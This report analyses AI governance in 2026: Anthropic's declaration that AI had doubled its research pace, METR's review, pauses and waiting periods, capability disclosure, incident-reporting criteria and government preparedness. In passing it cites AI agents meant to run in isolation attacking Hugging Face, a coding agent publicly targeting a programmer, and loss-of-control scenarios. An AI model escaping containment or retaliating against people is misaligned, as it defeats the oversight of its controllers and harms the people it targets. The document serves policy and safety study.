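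Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

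No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A company that reports only whether it has crossed the threshold therefore leaves out the most useful information, which is how close it is.

On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. According to KSL, it also concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

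Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and in the prospectus it filed that week, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, wrote on 6 November that by her reading Anthropic had already met it.

Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had determined the threshold was met, based on models it expected to build. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, says that Mythos 5.2 itself had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy applies as soon as Anthropic expects progress at double the earlier rate.

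| Date in 2026 | What happened | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's public risk report | Not reached |
| August | Private version of the same report | Estimate just below 2, and plausibly above it |
| Early November | Anthropic's prospectus | "May imminently meet" it |
| 5 November | METR's review | Plausibly crossed by mid-July |
| 10 November | Anthropic's determination | Met, on the basis of expected models |

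The wording that allowed the November decision would probably have allowed an earlier one. In August, Anthropic already had an estimate just below 2 and a new model that had finished training in July, with two more to follow by October, so it could reasonably have expected to pass 2 soon. If METR is right that the July models may have crossed the threshold, nearly four months passed before Anthropic declared it, which is more than seven months of progress at 1.9 times the old pace.

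Anthropic's estimate was more likely too high than too low, and an unnecessary declaration might have led to burdensome measures. These are reasons to start with a less burdensome response, such as an outside review, rather than to wait. Anthropic did begin such a review, and METR's staff started work two days before the public report came out.

### The response of 30 November

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the company's response in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. From then on, the company would have to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. It also paused releases.

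In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. By contrast, both of OpenAI's long pauses in training that year followed an incident. Anthropic had raised the standards it must meet before training and wanted time to reach them. It was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved, many of them from the teams that make the models more capable. It had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Before using important new algorithms in training, it was also checking whether they would make models harder to monitor.

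The policy had called for some of this in advance, at least in outline.

| Measure | Had the policy prescribed it? |
|---|---|
| Restricted clusters and security repairs | In outline, since Anthropic planned to make its AI harder to steal by this point |
| More staff for monitoring, and checks on new algorithms | In outline, since it planned to monitor all its AI development by this point |
| Delaying pretraining by at least six weeks | Apparently not |
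| Waiting 14 days before a model helps build others | Apparently not |
| Putting releases on hold | Apparently not |

The three measures that Anthropic seems to have added are also the ones that slow it down. In February it had dropped its general promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and 80,000 Hours describes its plans for this threshold as concerning security and monitoring. Anthropic therefore did more than its rule required, as OpenAI had with Astra. But nobody could have predicted that or relied on it beforehand, including a competitor deciding whether to slow down too.

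Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. At 1.9 times its earlier pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those six weeks as it used to make in about eleven. It won't lose all of that progress, because the delay applies to one pretraining run and staff can keep improving algorithms with the models they already have. If they do, the next model may be trained later but with better methods.

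The 14-day wait deals with the loop more directly because it applies to internal deployment, where a new model starts to speed up the next one. METR needs about two weeks for one time-horizon measurement, so evaluators could finish a first round of tests before the model joins the research. Two weeks is much too short to build a new safeguard if those tests turn up something serious. In that case the wait would help only if Anthropic extended it, so the rule needs to set a condition, as well as a date, for letting the model start work. Amodei also wants the law to require a waiting period, which would bind his competitors too.

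The hold on releases does the least to slow the loop. Anthropic's researchers were already getting most of their help from models that the public had never used, and holding back releases without limiting internal use would widen the gap between internal and public models. It would also leave outsiders with fewer models to test when they most need to know whether the faster pace is continuing. On 5 November, McCandlish had promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis of the speed-up within weeks. If that analysis included regular index scores for unreleased models, outsiders could follow the slope without waiting for a release.

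## Who is warned outside the company, and who can act

Publishing an index score warns everyone at once. That works for a speed-up in research, but some findings would help attackers if they became public too soon. If a developer discovers that its new model can break into a widely used browser, the browser's maker needs time to fix the flaws before criminals learn about them. So the developer has to warn a few people privately, and those people need the means to act.

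### From finder to defender

Security researchers already work this way with software flaws. They tell the software's maker privately and publish the details once the maker has had time to fix the problem. O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, propose a similar route for dangerous AI capabilities:

1. A finder, such as a developer's testing team or an independent researcher, notices that a model can do something dangerous.
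2. The finder sends the evidence to a coordinator, a government office that collects such reports. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary.
3. The coordinator picks out the important reports and passes them to defenders, which include government agencies, AI companies and firms that rent out computing power.
4. The defenders prepare while the finding is still private.

"Dual-use" here means that a capability can be used for attack or defence. In one invented example, a developer finds before release that its model is good at cyberattacks, and works with the government to use that skill to protect critical infrastructure. In another, an open-source tool for biological design becomes much more useful for designing pathogens. Nobody can recall the existing copies, but the government can follow the tool's progress and gradually develop countermeasures.

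A browser's maker can fix a flaw in it, but a model that finds flaws in all kinds of software threatens thousands of organisations at once. The coordinator therefore has to know the defenders before a warning comes. O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to appoint the coordinator, and Congress or the president to name a lead agency for each group of defenders.

Many of the experts interviewed complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities are too vague. A company that is unsure what to report might report everything and swamp the coordinator, or keep quiet for fear that its report would fall outside the legal protections.

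### Supervising the industry as a whole

A company rarely sees what is happening at its competitors. If the same trick for getting round refusals works on two companies' models, or several companies' models cross a warning threshold in the same month, only someone who receives reports from all of them will notice. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes that the coordinator watch for risks that build up across the models AI companies use internally, an approach borrowed from bank supervisors, who have watched for such risks across the whole banking system since the financial crisis.

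Mehta keeps the route from finder to defender and adds three measures that determine how strict a model's safeguards must be. The first estimates how much damage the model could do if it went wrong:

compute at risk = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the model's effective training computation. *A* is its autonomy and *R* is its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. If a company raises a model's reach from 0.1 to 0.5 by connecting it to more systems, the score rises fivefold, even though the model's weights and test results stay the same.

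The second measure is hours of adversarial testing, weighted towards independent testers with good access. In Mehta's provisional weights, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as an hour with only the ordinary interface. The third measure is a score for how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A model with a lot of compute at risk, little testing or erratic behaviour would need tighter controls, such as stricter network isolation, fewer tools or a slower rollout.

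Bank supervisors can also require extra capital during a lending boom. Mehta proposes a similar tool for AI, a Capability Surge Index, which combines the growth in compute at risk at the most important companies with recent threshold crossings and the slope of benchmark scores. When the index rose, the coordinator would have to decide publicly whether to tighten controls and give reasons. The index would trigger a review, as the Dutch signposts do for flood defences.

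Mehta's scales are relative, which is a weakness here. If every company's models became more autonomous together, *A* would stay the same, and the surge could be detected only from the benchmark slopes. The coordinator also has to know a model's real reach. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be working in isolation when they attacked Hugging Face, so their official reach would have been close to zero. Mehta would set a minimum reach for very capable models. However, Mehta has not tested any of the measures and concedes that they could give false assurance.

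The two US agencies that Mehta suggests as coordinators have no power to demand such reports. The government has also revoked the 2023 executive order that O'Brien and colleagues had based part of their proposal on.

### Warnings before harm and reports after it

A capability warning concerns what a model can do and doesn't require that anyone has been harmed. An incident report follows an event. OpenAI's 7 August announcement that Astra might have reached the Critical level was a capability warning, whereas its disclosures about Hugging Face were incident reports. Legislators find incidents easier to define, but an incident report comes too late to prevent the incident it describes.

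Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the main laws mostly count an event as an incident only after it causes harm. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, the theft of a model's weights is a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The EU's AI Act also requires harm for a serious incident, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. But a developer may know that someone has stolen its weights without ever learning what the thief does with them.

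Gomez and colleagues designed eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response:

- Assessors first check whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is within the scheme's scope.
- They escalate at once if a model has helped with a weapon of mass destruction, someone has taken its weights, or its developer has lost control of it. No harm has to follow.
- Otherwise they group incidents that share a cause, then judge the kind of harm and its severity.
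- They consider whether the incident is spreading across borders and whether the damage is permanent.
- A final check picks up near misses that reveal a weakness elsewhere.

They tried the criteria on ten incidents.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-backed cyber-espionage with Claude Code; non-consensual deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; Russian disinformation planted in chatbots' training data |
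| Alert other governments | An exposed database at a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work |
| No action | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military targeting with AI; OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities before a school shooting |

The criteria worked better for single, severe events such as the espionage campaign than for harm that accumulates. Grok's users created about 6,700 deepfakes an hour at the peak, and around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues escalated both cases after grouping the individual incidents. But they report that neither case reached the required severity in any one category of harm, because their scale did not properly cover distress or loss of dignity. Both escalations therefore depended more on the assessors'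 judgement than on the criteria.

The ricin case did not pass the first step because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and such confirmation may come too late to be useful. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian campaigns, which reports from AI companies would not have revealed. For ongoing harm, Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating when the rate changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. All ten cases were events, so the exercise provides little evidence about how assessors would treat a worrying test result.

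*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a definition of "incident" that includes some test results. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", which is a safety case about extreme dangers. Any event that weakens a claim in that case would count as an incident. Suppose the developer claims that its model can't help a programmer without security training to exploit software flaws. If a tester then gets the model to do so, the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours, even though no attack has occurred.

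The agency could coordinate emergency containment, investigate the model, and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. Ortega bases these powers on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. The proposal would depend heavily on developers writing precise claims, since hardly any event can weaken a vague one. It also covers only released models, so it would not have applied to the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too.

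### Preparing the government's side

A government that receives a warning needs a plan for it. China has a general emergency plan, which its Emergency Response Law divides into four phases: preventing and preparing for disasters, watching for signs and issuing warnings, carrying out rescues and other emergency measures, and rebuilding. In February 2025 the national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, the standards committee TC260 issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

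*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) shows how developers' safety frameworks could fit into the first two phases. In the first, a developer would announce its tests, its capability thresholds and the safeguards for each. In the second, it would run the tests at set intervals. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have already published a voluntary framework of this kind, with "yellow lines" as warning thresholds and "red lines" that can stop further development or release.

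Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make such frameworks compulsory, because China's existing rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security. Even compulsory frameworks would help little in the last two phases, because a developer can restrict its own model but can't organise hospitals or restore an electricity grid.

Governments can also prepare too narrowly. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for abilities that would help a government in many crises, without first deciding which is most likely.

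They begin with four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, a dangerous concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each, they vary three features, such as whether someone intended the outcome and whether the AI acted on its own. Otherwise, planners might fill the list with versions of the crisis they already have in mind. For example, 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism.

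The team then rates each government ability against each scenario, asking whether it would help, whether officials could improvise it in time, whether there is a substitute, how effective it would be, and what harm it might do to others. Finally, they compare priorities under different rules. One government might want abilities that are useful in almost every scenario, while another might care only about the worst cases.

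So far the team has rated 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, using its own judgement instead of a panel of experts. Coordinating institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only abilities that could stop a crisis outright. Containing a model's deployment ranked first under that rule, with a decisive effect in 32% of scenarios. A government could therefore start on coordination before deciding which risks worry it most, but coordination alone would seldom end the crisis.

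The ratings also suggest that officials could not improvise 12 of the 13 abilities in time. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 abilities at once, with no substitutes. If each had a 90% chance of being ready, independently of the others, all 12 would be ready only 28% of the time. There are too few ratings to base a budget on, but they are a good reason to rehearse the whole response instead of checking its parts separately. Mengesha and colleagues leave open which signal should trigger the response.

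### What was in force at the end of 2026

Zhang and colleagues list the main reporting deadlines in Europe and the American states. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes a federal bill with a similar reporting duty.

| Rule | Status | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A voluntary way to comply with binding duties in the AI Act | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches |
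| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours for safety incidents |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill introduced in July 2026 | 72 hours for critical safety incidents |

Another federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, comes closer to requiring a capability warning. It would require a company to report an internal model that has shown "when unprompted" that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. Anthropic's models might already fit this description, depending on how a court read "unprompted". Bills that Congress does not pass before a new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

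The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises. In June the president ordered a voluntary scheme that lets the government examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the process.

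Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing. The internal team and the auditor report to the company's board, which can order the company to stop but can't protect a power station or use a government's authority to warn the makers of vulnerable software. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* notes that the signatories left open whether the measures might later become law.

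In early December, the companies agreed on deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives 31 December for the internal team and the auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards. The board committees are also supposed to meet by the end of January. At the same meeting, officials and companies discussed recent AI discoveries that bear on the security of cryptography, and repeated the government's view that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". So findings reach the government informally, but outsiders can't tell which ones or how quickly.

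A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. If the period began with its announcement on 4 October, the report is due at the start of February.

After a summit in September, the United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents, Axios reported. It is unclear whether either government would use it to warn the other about a capability before anyone had misused it.

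There is little public sign of a government plan for such a warning. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should set off an emergency response. Britain reviewed all 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, but its risk register treats AI as a long-term pressure rather than a possible sudden emergency.

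Other countries have similar gaps. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and cross-border exercises were among the clearest weaknesses. Such a survey would miss any secret government plans, but a company with a warning to deliver couldn't follow those plans either.

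### Legal limits on the pace of research

A warning that AI is speeding up AI research is especially hard to act on, because there may be no particular flaw to fix or attack to prevent. The available response is to slow or redirect the research.

Fist and Khan, of the American think tank Institute for Progress, want the government to be able to slow AI down, though they are not certain that doing so would do more good than harm. They would first specify thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The company could keep using its staff and chips, so this should be cheaper than a pause.

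Such thresholds would need better evidence than the public has now. Even METR, which saw Anthropic's internal data, could not determine whether the company had crossed its own threshold. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish more about how AI progress works and how much of their research they have automated. They argue that leading companies in America and China probably already understand most industry-level technical measures, so publishing them would reveal little. They would keep this disclosure voluntary and legally require companies to disclose only how they manage the risks.

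In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how fast progress could become if AI did all AI research. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The estimate depends on *r*, which compares the growth in AI's research effort with the rising difficulty of new ideas. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below. Estimates from three fields of AI research put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

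These estimates rest on limited data, and a shortage of computation for experiments could prevent the acceleration. But a legislature could not design a response from scratch at that speed, so Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures beforehand. Their three priorities are finding out how far companies have automated research, developing ways to steer and constrain it, and preparing society for the effects.

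To get warning of a jump in capability, governments could require companies to report standard indicators, such as the share of research contributions that come from AI. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either cover internal AI research poorly or don't specify which indicators to report. Governments could also place auditors inside companies, as the American nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants. To act on a warning, they could limit how much capabilities may grow in a given period, or arrange with data centres to pause particular research jobs. Chan and colleagues also suggest emergency plans, and war games to test whether anyone could carry out these measures in time.

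Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the most specific proposal in his essay of 30 November. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describe the five rules he wants in law:

- Companies assess the risks of training and using a model internally, as well as of releasing it.
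- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models.
- Independent evaluators get the same kind of access as employees.
- A new frontier model waits 60 to 90 days before it helps to improve later ones.
- The authorities can block training or deployment if capabilities pass certain limits without matching progress on safeguards.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic itself is trying a wait of only 14 days. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow at most four rounds of self-improvement a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 14-day wait 26. A longer wait would also give engineers time to start on a safeguard, though one that takes three months to build might still not be ready.

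The wait limits the number of rounds, but not how much each model improves on the last. Chan and colleagues' limit on capability growth would cover that if regulators had a measure that companies could not game. The law would also have to define a new model, because developers can keep improving an existing one through post-training, and a company might claim that a much stronger version was only an update. Amodei would exempt safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so regulators would need to distinguish it from research that makes models more capable. Better tools for monitoring experiments, for example, could help with both.

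### Regulators, incumbents and foreign rivals

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan depends entirely on the regulator. In remarks that Freedom Bunker reprints, he says Amodei devotes pages to making AI behave well and none to the officials who could shut it down.

Some supporters of regulation share this worry. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could slow every company except one it favours. Mehta adds that officials could use safety reports to spy on companies, demand backdoors into their systems, or punish those that fall out of political favour. Mehta's remedies include legal limits on the use of reported data, appeals to the courts, and powers for the coordinator that expire unless legislators renew them.

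Amodei's fixed waiting period would apply to every frontier developer, which leaves officials little room for favouritism. But he would also let a qualified agency extend the wait. This could be necessary when tests reveal a serious danger, though an official could abuse the power. To limit that risk, the agency could be required to publish its reasons and face a quick appeal, at least for any extension beyond a set length.

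Le Pogam also argues that large companies with many lawyers will write the rules and shut out newcomers. Anthropic does have an interest in such a law, since it has already accepted a delay and the law would impose one on its competitors. Rules that apply only at the frontier would spare most small companies, but a newcomer would have to meet all of them just as it caught up. However, a waiting period also slows the leader's research, which helps others catch up. According to InfoCom, Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules.

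President Trump argues that rules should be lighter because China could catch up. Amodei's answer is to protect the American lead by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, cutting off Chinese access to data centres abroad, and guarding model weights and algorithms. Chan and colleagues would also develop ways to verify international agreements, so each country could check whether the other was slowing down.

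Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day halt to all research would use up between a quarter and half of that lead. The waiting period would use up less, because staff could carry on with the previous model. How much less depends on how much of the research AI does. While people still do most of it, losing the newest model for three months would slow a company modestly, but a company that had automated nearly everything would slow down much more.
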